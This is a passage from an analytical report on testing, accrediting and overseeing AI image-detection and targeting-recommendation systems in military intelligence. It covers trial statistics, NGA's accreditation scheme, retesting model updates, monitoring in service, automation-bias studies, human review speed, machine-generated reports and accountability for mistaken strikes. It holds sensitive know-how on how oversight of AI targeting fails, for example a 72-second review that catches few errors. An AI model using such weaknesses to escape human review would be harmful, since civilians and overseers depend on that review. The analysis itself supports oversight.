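Finally, testers should run the whole chain with the people who will use it. In an exercise, they could plant target records that still list a building as a barracks after it has become a school, and count how many reach the approving officer unchallenged. The chain can fail even if the detector works perfectly. Testing the detector alone could not have exposed the reported failure at Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the target database.

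### How many trials are enough

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. A model that makes no errors in 300 trials has therefore shown an error rate under about 1 percent. Each error in the test raises the number of trials needed:

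| Errors in the test | Trials to show under 1% | Trials to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

An error rate under 1 percent still allows up to ten mistakes over 1,000 targets, roughly the number that Maven reportedly suggested on the first day of the war with Iran. Staff who catch all 60 planted records in an exercise could likewise still be missing up to 5 percent of such records.

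A model has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. A supplier whose model fails will be tempted to ask for another attempt, and five attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass to 71 percent. The report therefore has to include the failed attempts to avoid misleading its readers.

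Wrong labels also limit how accurately a test can measure a model's error rate. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about six errors in 300 trials. Someone then has to settle each disagreement between the model and the labels with better evidence, such as a ground photograph.

All these figures assume independent trials, but neighbouring image squares are not independent. In the garrison image, where each square overlaps its neighbours by 128 pixels, about 44 percent of the pixels in a typical square also appear in another. Even squares that don't overlap have the same sun, haze, sensor and soil, and often the same labeller. If the detector works on one square, it will probably work on the next for the same reasons.

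A standard correction divides the number of squares by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of squares per image and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same image. For 3,000 squares, 30 from each of 100 images, a correlation of 0.3 gives a divisor of 9.7, so the squares are equivalent to about 310 independent trials. If the model makes no errors, the test then shows an error rate under 1 percent, whereas treating all the squares as independent would wrongly suggest 0.1 percent. Testers can't calculate the correlation from a test with no errors, so they have to estimate it from earlier tests. If they can't, the cautious choice is to count each site as one trial.

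### NGA's accreditation scheme

NGA has its own scheme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). It launched the scheme as a pilot and said that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). The pilot covers the whole American GEOINT community, which according to Breaking Defense includes the armed services, intelligence agencies, companies, universities and international partners. NGA would judge models by their maturity. Whitworth told Federal News Network that the scheme was about "just the quality of the model", not necessarily autonomy.

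He wanted it for positive identification, which means establishing that an object is what the attacker thinks it is. A mistake there might lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation or an alliance", he said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. He also hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Defense Department.

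By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by a partner in the intelligence community. Whitworth (2025) announced this in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* and said NGA had also set criteria for its model card, a short document that normally describes a model's purpose, data and test results. He promised a swift, repeatable process, unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval that US agencies require before software runs on their networks.

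Whitworth also invited others to apply for assurance that their models would "operate with integrity and precision". This goes further than the original description, which concerned development and test procedures. In the same speech he said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and that the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models run. NGA Maven's delay had improved by 80 percent in a year. He gave no error rate, and a fast model can still mistake a school for a barracks.

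In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to companies in what it called a computer-vision model accreditation campaign, which ran through 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process and reports that firms with accredited models could have an advantage when competing for contracts, because buyers would regard those models as vetted for operational use. NGA doesn't appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell how many models entered, how many failed or what the accredited models can do. The failure rate would be particularly useful, because accreditation provides little information about a model if every applicant passes.

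The scheme's independence is also uncertain. NGA says it put AGAIM under Mark Munsell's governance duties when it appointed him chief AI officer. He was also to recommend and prioritise new AI projects while remaining head of the directorate for data and digital innovation. Separate staff may well do the evaluations, but an official who wants more AI in use and oversees its accreditation has a reason to prefer quick approvals.

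### Whether a sound method is enough

Approving a developer's method is useful because NGA can't test every model in every country. A developer who tests models on regions they weren't trained on, keeps test data closed and reports failures will give users more accurate performance figures than one who doesn't. A sound method may also carry over to the next version of the model, while a test score applies only to the version tested.

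Accreditation doesn't show that the model works in a given theatre. Similarly, a laboratory's accreditation for measuring lead in water doesn't show that a particular well is safe. Al-Emadi and colleagues used the same training procedure throughout their climate-zone tests, but their detectors did worse outside the zone that supplied their training images.

A command therefore also needs a local test, and even a small one is useful. If a detector finds 54 of 60 launchers from separate sites in the theatre, its recall is probably between 80 and 95 percent. A test of this size could be good enough for cueing and would quickly expose a detector whose recall had dropped to 50 percent. Before a war, the test would have to use peacetime images, in which launchers stand in rows in the open, so staff would have to repeat it once the opponent started hiding them. A test on launchers also can't show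 whether a model mistakes schools for barracks, so that needs a separate test on local schools.

The 90-day process makes seasonal coverage harder too. A test using only images from one spring and summer would contain little or no snow in most northern countries. Evaluators can add archived winter images, and the accreditation should record whether they did.

### American, British and European rules

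Test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office call for separate tests of the model, its integration into a system, the way people work with it and its performance in operations. Pentagon Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These are trials with typical users under realistic conditions, and they should expose a detector that doesn't give users the information they need. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires further testing when a weapon's software changes. It doesn't clearly extend to software that only recommends targets to people, although a wrong recommendation can have the same result as a fault in a weapon's software.

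Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive, puts more weight on who is accountable for the risk. It covers AI systems from design to disposal. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from top officials or ministers. This makes it harder for a doubtful model to enter service because everyone assumed someone else had approved it. But JSP 936 sets no general figure for acceptable error, so the value of a minister's approval depends on the quality of the test evidence.

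The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which leaves their validation and accreditation largely to national governments. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper published by the European Defence Agency in May 2025, brings together definitions, ethical and legal questions, human factors, and methods of verification and validation. Shared definitions would help when 18 NATO members pool their satellites, because a detector that one country calls "validated" ought to have passed tests that the others recognise. However, no armed force has to follow the paper's advice.

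Researchers at the University of York offer a method for building the argument itself, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the larger system and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the training and test data suit the requirements.
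4. Justify the choice of model and the way engineers trained it.
5. Verify the model against the requirements with data kept out of training.
6. Show that it still meets them once it runs inside the real system.

A safety case is a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence that a critic can examine. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection and Alert System* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) builds one for a satellite that detects wildfires on board and sends alerts to the ground. It starts from the harm, such as a fire the system misses or reports in the wrong place, and derives the model's requirements from that.

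This order of work would have helped with the ten launchers, because an engineer who starts from the hazard "headquarters wrongly believes that a launcher has left" will soon find that 90 percent recall is too low. Of the four approaches, York's gives the most direct protection against a bad specification, but the wildfire case is easier than a military one in two respects. Firefighters find out fairly soon whether there was a fire, while an attacker may never learn what a building was for. Fires also don't change their appearance to avoid detection, whereas military targets may, so a military safety case would need to cover deception in both its hazards and its evidence, and give both an expiry date.

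Under any of these approaches, someone who neither built the model nor wants to buy it still needs to examine the evidence. The US Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly for this purpose. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans of major programmes and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the systems work.

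### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual on testing AI appeared, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ordered an end to its contractor support. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Cutting 48 salaries would save only a small part of that, so most of the savings must have come from contractors, who did much of the technical analysis.

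The services have their own test agencies, but they are also the ones that want the weapons, so it is useful for an outsider to repeat part of their review. Overlap is still a reasonable concern, since a programme may answer to several layers of reviewers. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless. Efficiency may not have been the only motive, since CNN reported, citing unnamed officials, that the cuts followed concern within the administration about the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield.

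The cuts leave about half as many people to read the test plans while the number of AI systems grows. They don't abolish any test, and nobody has shown that they let a faulty imagery model into service. AGAIM can't easily make up for the lost staff, because NGA develops models itself and evaluates procedures, whereas the test office evaluates how a whole system performs with its users.

### When the model changes every few weeks

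An accreditation applies to the version of a model that the evaluators examined, and versions now change quickly. GAMBLER, an NGA system, lets troops in the field train a new model for a specific need in "hours or days, instead of months", according to Whitworth. MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection* reports that in its July 2026 request for worldwide change detection, NGA asked suppliers to continuously improve their AI models. A supplier that updates its model every week would release about 12 new versions during a 90-day process.

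Banning updates would be a mistake, because a frozen model gets worse as the opponent adapts. Repeating the full accreditation each time would amount to much the same thing. The sensible course is to fit the retest to the change, for example like this:

| Change | What to retest | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | False alarms, misses and analysts' workload at that threshold | The command using the model, within agreed limits |
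| Retraining on more images | Every class and region, and the calibration of scores | A tester independent of the developer |
| New sensor or new class of object | The same, with fresh test images | The accrediting authority |
| New language model for summaries | Each claim in a sample of summaries, against its source | An independent tester |
| New use, such as nominating targets | The whole chain with its users | The accrediting authority and the responsible commander |

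A retest of an updated detector should compare it with the old version image by image. Suppose each version finds 900 of 1,000 launchers. The new version may still find 60 launchers in the open that the old one missed, and miss 60 under nets that the old one found. If the opponent has just started to use nets, the update makes the detector worse at finding the launchers the opponent now hides.

Each update should be compared with the accredited version as well as with the previous one. If the rules let each update lose one percentage point of recall against the version before it, ten updates can take a detector from 90 percent to 80 percent. A closed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a supplier submits 20 versions that are no better than the original, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Testers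 therefore need new images regularly and a record of every version submitted.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes future changes, the tests for each and the limits on them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. An accrediting authority could approve routine retraining in the same way, but any change of use would still need a new decision.

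Troops who train a model in the morning and need it in the afternoon can't run 300 independent trials. If they use it only to point a drone at likely vehicles, ten correct results in thirty quick checks would be enough. If its detections also go onto a shared map, each one should be labeled with the model's version and permitted use.

### Monitoring in service

Analysts can monitor a detector by checking its output against its accredited precision. If that figure is 80 percent, they can examine 50 randomly chosen detections a week and raise an alarm when 34 or fewer are correct. If precision is still 80 percent, chance will cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of weeks. If it has fallen to 60 percent, a single week's sample will trigger the alarm nine times in ten.

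Users sometimes notice a decline without any such scheme. Via Satellite (2024) reports that a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that operators in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses the Maven Smart System, switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy degrade. This is encouraging because it suggests that these soldiers were not relying on the system blindly and could stop using part of it.

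Operators are less likely to notice a rise in missed launchers, though, and finding them through random checks takes a lot of work. If one of the garrison image's roughly 1,400 unmarked squares contains a missed launcher, an analyst who examines 100 at random has a 7 percent chance of finding it. She will usually do better by starting with squares that scored just below the threshold, or by checking the detector against launchers another sensor has already found. An armed force can also park its own vehicles at known positions, under nets and in the open, and see how many the detector reports from the next satellite pass.

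## Human review

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a message that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, posted on the twelfth day of the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper promises that a person will be present when the decision is made, but he doesn't say how much time or information that person will have, which could be as little as ten seconds and a one-line summary.

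A person is present in the chain if a strike can't go ahead without their approval. Their review is effective if it stops a good share of the wrong recommendations. The approval log doesn't show whether a reviewer is effective or only present. Suppose an officer rejects five of 1,000 recommendations and approves the rest. She may have caught every error if five were wrong, but she missed at least 45 if 50 were wrong, and the log would look the same in both cases. Her command could measure how many errors she stops by planting known ones, as in the exercise with outdated target records.

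### Four conditions for effective review

To catch wrong recommendations, a human reviewer needs enough time, access to the underlying image, evidence independent of the model, and authority to stop the process. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer with these resources catches 40 of them, 10 go undetected.

If the reviewer has time to examine only one recommendation in ten and must approve the rest unchecked, she would catch about four errors. More likely, she would spend a few seconds on every recommendation and check whatever is quickest, such as whether the form is complete. She would then notice a missing coordinate but not that the target is a school.

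The best-known account of such a review concerns a database of people, not satellite images. Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, their check could not catch cases where the system had mistaken a male civilian for a militant.

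A reviewer who has enough time but can't see the satellite image can only check whether the written summary makes sense, and a summary of a false detection usually does. She also needs to see beyond the image tile that contains the detection, because a playground may lie in the next tile. If the image comes from radar, she can't make real use of it without training.

A reviewer who has the image and enough time can catch the model's misreadings, but she may still lack independent evidence. Suppose the model makes 50 errors when identifying barracks. In 20 of them it misread the image, and in the other 30 the building looks just like a barracks but now has another use. By studying the image, she can catch at most the first 20. For the others she needs something the model didn't use, such as a local website, a ground photograph or a report from someone who has been there.

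Even her reading of the image is only partly independent if she sees the model's answer first. In the NGA cycle that Rear Admiral Baker described, according to MeriTalk, computer vision runs before the analyst looks at the images and helps choose them. She could record her own reading before the software shows the model's box, but this takes longer and doesn't help with images the model didn't select for her.

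A reviewer who catches 40 errors can't stop any of them without the authority to reject recommendations. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target was in this position. Software design can also weaken a reviewer's authority. If a recommendation goes forward unless somebody objects within two minutes, a busy reviewer approves it by doing nothing. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a page of reasons, she will probably refuse less often, though her signature may still make her responsible for the strike.

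Reviewers also stop some correct recommendations. If a reviewer wrongly stops 5 percent of the 950 correct ones, attackers lose or delay about 48 valid targets while avoiding 40 mistaken strikes. If a mistaken strike is 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity, review does far more good than harm. But when a detection is used to cue a drone, having a person check every one may do more harm than good.

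### Whether 72 seconds is a real figure

Descriptions of the Maven Smart System often cite both a targeting cell of 20 people and a rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour. If the 20 people divide the work equally, they have 72 seconds for each recommendation (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). This assumes that they do nothing but review and that only one person looks at each item. If two people must agree, each has 36 seconds. A ten-minute check would need about 167 reviewers to keep up.

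The calculation is a useful illustration, but nobody has reported a cell of 20 that worked at this rate. Both figures seem to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps had a cell of roughly 20 people match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The figure of 1,000 is what Army leaders hoped "firing units" could achieve on the battlefield, measured in decisions per hour and including decisions to dismiss a target. Those units may have far more than 20 people.

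The 1,000 figure began as a hope about how many decisions people could make, but later accounts changed its meaning. In August 2024, the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* replaced decisions with targets. Whitworth, then NGA's director, still called the figure a "new vision" in May 2025. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, attributing the claim to Whitworth via The Register.

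The figure of 20 has a firmer basis. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace it to a 2024 analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET, a Georgetown research centre, and say it was reached in 2022. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. But the comparison measures efficiency, so it isn't evidence that 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000 did.

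The reported pace of strikes in the Iran war was much slower than 1,000 targets an hour. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they could spend about 29 minutes on each target, enough to study an image and search for the site's name. The real number of reviewers isn't public, and the pace may have been faster in the first hour. Even so, the number of strikes alone doesn't prove that people had no time to think.

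Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, makes the best argument that software could improve review. In an interview that CSIS quotes, he said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who spent an hour on a site had 108 seconds for analysis. If software collects the data and the analyst still spends an hour on the site, that time grows more than 30-fold. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and collecting data is useful when it leads an analyst to a file that contradicts the target record. But he is right that analysts don't have to rush their judgements just because the software is faster.

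The effect of faster targeting on human review depends on how commanders use the time saved. CSIS relays an unnamed NGA official's claim that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. If a command with the same number of reviewers uses all of that speed to process 50 times as many targets, the time available for each review falls from half an hour to 36 seconds.

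### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for it. Reporting on the Minab strike doesn't show who relied on AI or for what, so experiments are a better source on how the bias works.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI system, and as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most.

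The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to targeting officers, though the pattern might. If it does, a short course such as the Army's planned eight-hour block could take soldiers who know nothing and are wary, and leave them knowing a little and trusting too much. The Army could find out by testing operators with planted errors before and after the course.

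Radiologists are a closer match for imagery analysts, since they also read images for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. These are the radiologists' correct ratings, in percent:

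| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the experts gave the right answer less than half the time, though all of them could see the image. This result probably applies fairly directly to an analyst who sees a model's label beside a picture. The percentages may not, because neighbouring grades on the medical scale are easy to confuse, and a launcher and a fuel truck may be easier or harder to tell apart.

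A detector can also mislead people by marking nothing. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who saw a detector's marks with 19 who judged the same 60 cases without them. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the detector got wrong. Readers with the detector found fewer cancers than readers without it, and the difference was largest for the cancers it had failed to mark properly. The detector is old, and real cases would contain fewer of its failures. But an analyst who has learned to expect a box around every launcher has the same reason to overlook one without a box.

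*Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) reports a similar effect in a task closer to soldiers' work. People looked for targets hidden in terrain while a headset display pointed to some of them. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Satellite workstations differ from headset displays, though both direct the eye to one part of a scene.

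People and models can work well together despite these laboratory results. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with about 80,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.1 in the double-reading group, and did 44 percent less reading.

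An armed force could copy this arrangement from cancer screening by giving a second reader every recommendation that might involve a civilian building, but it couldn't assume the same benefit. Screening software works on images much like those its developers tested it on, and biopsies reveal many of its mistakes. Military software may lack these advantages, and an enemy who learns about it can hide targets under nets.

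### Whether heat maps help people catch errors

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. In principle, an analyst who sees that the answer "launcher" was based mostly on a patch of snow should reject it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps. The researchers also built deliberately faulty models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two figures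 could be due to chance. Many of the faulty models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, but this didn't reliably stop the clinicians from being misled.

With practice, imagery analysts might be better than hospital clinicians at using heat maps to catch a model's errors, since most clinicians are neither radiologists nor experts on AI. But practice wouldn't remove the main limit, which is that a heat map can highlight a plausible feature even when the detector is wrong. If a detector calls a school a barracks because of its large yard, the heat map will highlight the yard, which is what an analyst would expect to see for a barracks.

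Some heat maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, apparently because they mostly traced edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, so a buyer should ask which method a supplier uses and repeat the experiment.

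Making people think before they see an AI's answer has worked better than explaining the answer to them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked the software less. Choosing targets is very different from choosing ingredients, but military users may well dislike such software too. A command that selects software by user satisfaction could then end up with the version that makes its staff least careful.

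### Reports that no human hand touched

At a conference in Washington on 3 June 2025, Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating intelligence that no person had worked on. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* (Freedberg, 2025) quotes him calling the products "100 percent machine-generated". Each carries a frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask more questions.

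The frame also contains a matrix that distinguishes machine exploitation (software interprets the image) from machine dissemination (software sends out the result). The risks are very different, because if an analyst interprets the image and software only distributes the report, a person has still judged the content. Software also fills in the matrix, using information in the product. An NGA spokesperson said the agency could not release the template or the full wording, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it makes the distinction.

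Tom's Hardware later wrote that Maven would begin transmitting such reports by June 2026. It used the same quotation Freedberg had published in June 2025, when Whitworth spoke of a template NGA had already adopted. The 2026 date is probably a mistake, and the reports had very likely begun by then. There is no public information on how many reports NGA sends, what they cover or how often they are wrong.

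The main argument for machine-generated reports is that there are too many images for people to review, so most would otherwise get no report. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), even with no days off, and the company has launched more satellites since. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Bredenkamp told Congress on NGA's behalf that the agency needs AI to process its growing data and meet the needs of its military users.

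Human review also takes time. If a program detects that a port has emptied overnight, a commander may prefer an unchecked report now to a checked one tomorrow. People make mistakes too. The analysts who misread the tanker trucks in Iraq were experienced, and no software had misled them. A program at least applies the same rule to every image.

But at this scale, even a small error rate produces many errors. Whitworth said NGA makes millions of detections a day. If the agency turned one million of them into reports without review, and 99 percent were right, it would issue 10,000 false reports a day. The label wouldn't help a reader find them, because it describes how NGA made the report, not how often such reports are wrong. A president has neither the image nor the training to check a report, and a reader who asks questions needs an analyst to answer them, which brings back the work the agency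 had saved.

The label marking a report as machine-made also gets lost when somebody copies a finding such as "launcher garrison" into a target record that has no field for the label. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA was starting to train industry's models on its own collection of reports. If machine-made reports enter that collection, later models can learn the mistakes of earlier ones, so NGA should keep those reports separate.

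Whitworth called for "AI humility" and said that a person may need to double-check a model's output in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Two weeks earlier he had described warning, targeting and safety as the core of NGA's work, so applying this strictly would require human review of most of what the agency does. The need for review should instead depend on how the output is used. A program can direct another sensor to a location without human approval, but a person should examine the image before the program's report is used to support a target.

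### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow that received the warning, told his superiors it was a false alarm, even though the computer had given it the highest level of reliability. He was right, and investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

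Petrov had very little time, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour and Soviet leaders needed some of that to choose a response. David Hoffman (1999), who interviewed him for the Washington Post's *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, reports that Petrov decided within about five minutes.

There was less independent evidence than the story usually suggests. Ground radar had detected no missiles, but radar can't see over the horizon, and any missiles would have needed several more minutes to rise above it. The screens would have been empty at that stage even during an attack, so they provided almost no evidence. The five reported launches also weren't independent of one another, since they came from the same system and had the same cause.

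Petrov was helped by knowledge that didn't come from the satellite. He thought that the United States would begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the warning system was new and had faults. Suppose he believed that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like this one. The number of missiles would then favour a false alarm by 50 to 1. That is strong evidence, but it depends on a guess about American strategy, and it would have misled him if the attack had begun with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. Petrov himself told the BBC's Pavel Aksenov (2013), in *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world*, that the odds had been 50-50.

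He also had less authority than a reviewer should have. He could not order or prevent a launch, only report to his superiors, and he told Aksenov that the rules required decisions to be based on what the computer showed. It is unclear whether the Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone if he had reported the warning as real.

Petrov's good judgement doesn't show that the procedure was reliable. An officer who dismissed every alarm, including real ones, would have had the same result that night. By the rule for error-free trials, a single success is compatible with an error rate as high as 95 percent. A procedure that relies on the duty officer overruling both the computer and the regulations will fail when a more obedient officer is on shift.

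A better procedure would have required confirmation from a different kind of sensor. In 1983 this would have used up perhaps half of the warning time, a serious loss when missiles may be on their way. An attacker targeting a building that has stood in the same place for ten years loses almost nothing by waiting for a second source.

### Control, judgement and Directive 3000.09

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Many governments and campaigners have adopted it, though they don't agree on a definition. The United States prefers the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the US government said that no single level of judgement suits every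 situation, and that judgement about force is different from control over a weapon.

Judgement and control can exist without each other. A commander who studies a warship for an hour and fires a missile that she can't recall has exercised judgement, but she has no control once it is in the air. An officer who approves a strike every 72 seconds controls each weapon, in the sense that none flies without his click, but he may exercise hardly any judgement. The American phrase is therefore closer to what effective review needs, but the word "appropriate" lets a command decide for itself that 72 seconds is enough. "Meaningful" is just as vague, although the people who use it generally want a stricter rule. A minimum standard for review could prevent some misuse of the technology, although Balis and O'Neill object that neither more control nor closer oversight will prevent it.

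The directive, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, covers only weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank possible targets for the operator. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

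Probasco describes the Maven Smart System as a decision-support system and names Directive 3000.09 as the Pentagon's main policy on the responsible use of AI. As worded, however, the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, unless that software is part of a weapon. That boundary is becoming harder to draw, because a Maven user can go from a detection to a strike order on one screen. A lawyer could argue that the map, the ranking and the missile together form one semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could reply that an officer still selects each target. The dispute would then depend on whether accepting the top entry on a ranked list counts as selecting it.

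The rules may loosen even for systems the directive covers. Tom's Hardware reports that Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. But according to the same article, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires reports to Congress on waivers of the directive and classifies targeting as an inherently governmental function. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would forbid the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.

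A reviewer could probably satisfy that last requirement with a single click. To make review effective, a rule for decision-support software would also have to limit how many recommendations one person may receive per hour and block any strike for which the reviewer has not opened the image.

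## Accountability

When an officer approves a strike with a single click, her name on the order doesn't settle who must account for the strike if the building was a clinic. "Accountability" can mean several things. Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and why. Legal responsibility means that a person or a state has broken the law. Liability is the duty to pay for the harm or repair it.

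A government can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA's director explained the error to Congress, and the agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, but nobody stood trial. The United States made a voluntary payment of $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and paid China $28 million for the embassy building.

### What each party controls

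Suppose a missile hits a clinic in a building that once belonged to the launcher garrison. A detector marked the building as a barracks, and nobody corrected the error.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Image provider | The image's date, sharpness and position | That the image was old or its terrain data poor |
| Labeller | The class names on training images | That clinics and barracks can look alike from above |
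| Model developer | Training, testing and documentation | How often the model mistakes clinics for barracks, if it tested for this |
| Integrator | Links between databases, and what the screen shows | That the screen put a new date beside an old judgement |
| Accrediting body | The uses and regions it approves | That no test had included local clinics |
| Analyst | The reading of the image and its wording | Visible signs of a clinic, such as ambulances |
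| Targeting staff | Vetting, no-strike checks and the choice of sources | That every source went back to one old record |
| Commander | The pace of the campaign, and approval or refusal | That staff had skipped checks or ignored alerts |

All eight had some control, but fault also depends on what each could reasonably have known and what their job required. A labeller who chose the wrong class two years earlier could hardly have foreseen the strike. The commander knew that a mistake could kill civilians, but she couldn't know how often the model confuses clinics with barracks unless the developer had measured it and somebody had told her. The developer is best placed to discover the weakness and the commander is best placed to stop the strike, so the people between them have to pass the information on.

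### What a vendor answers for

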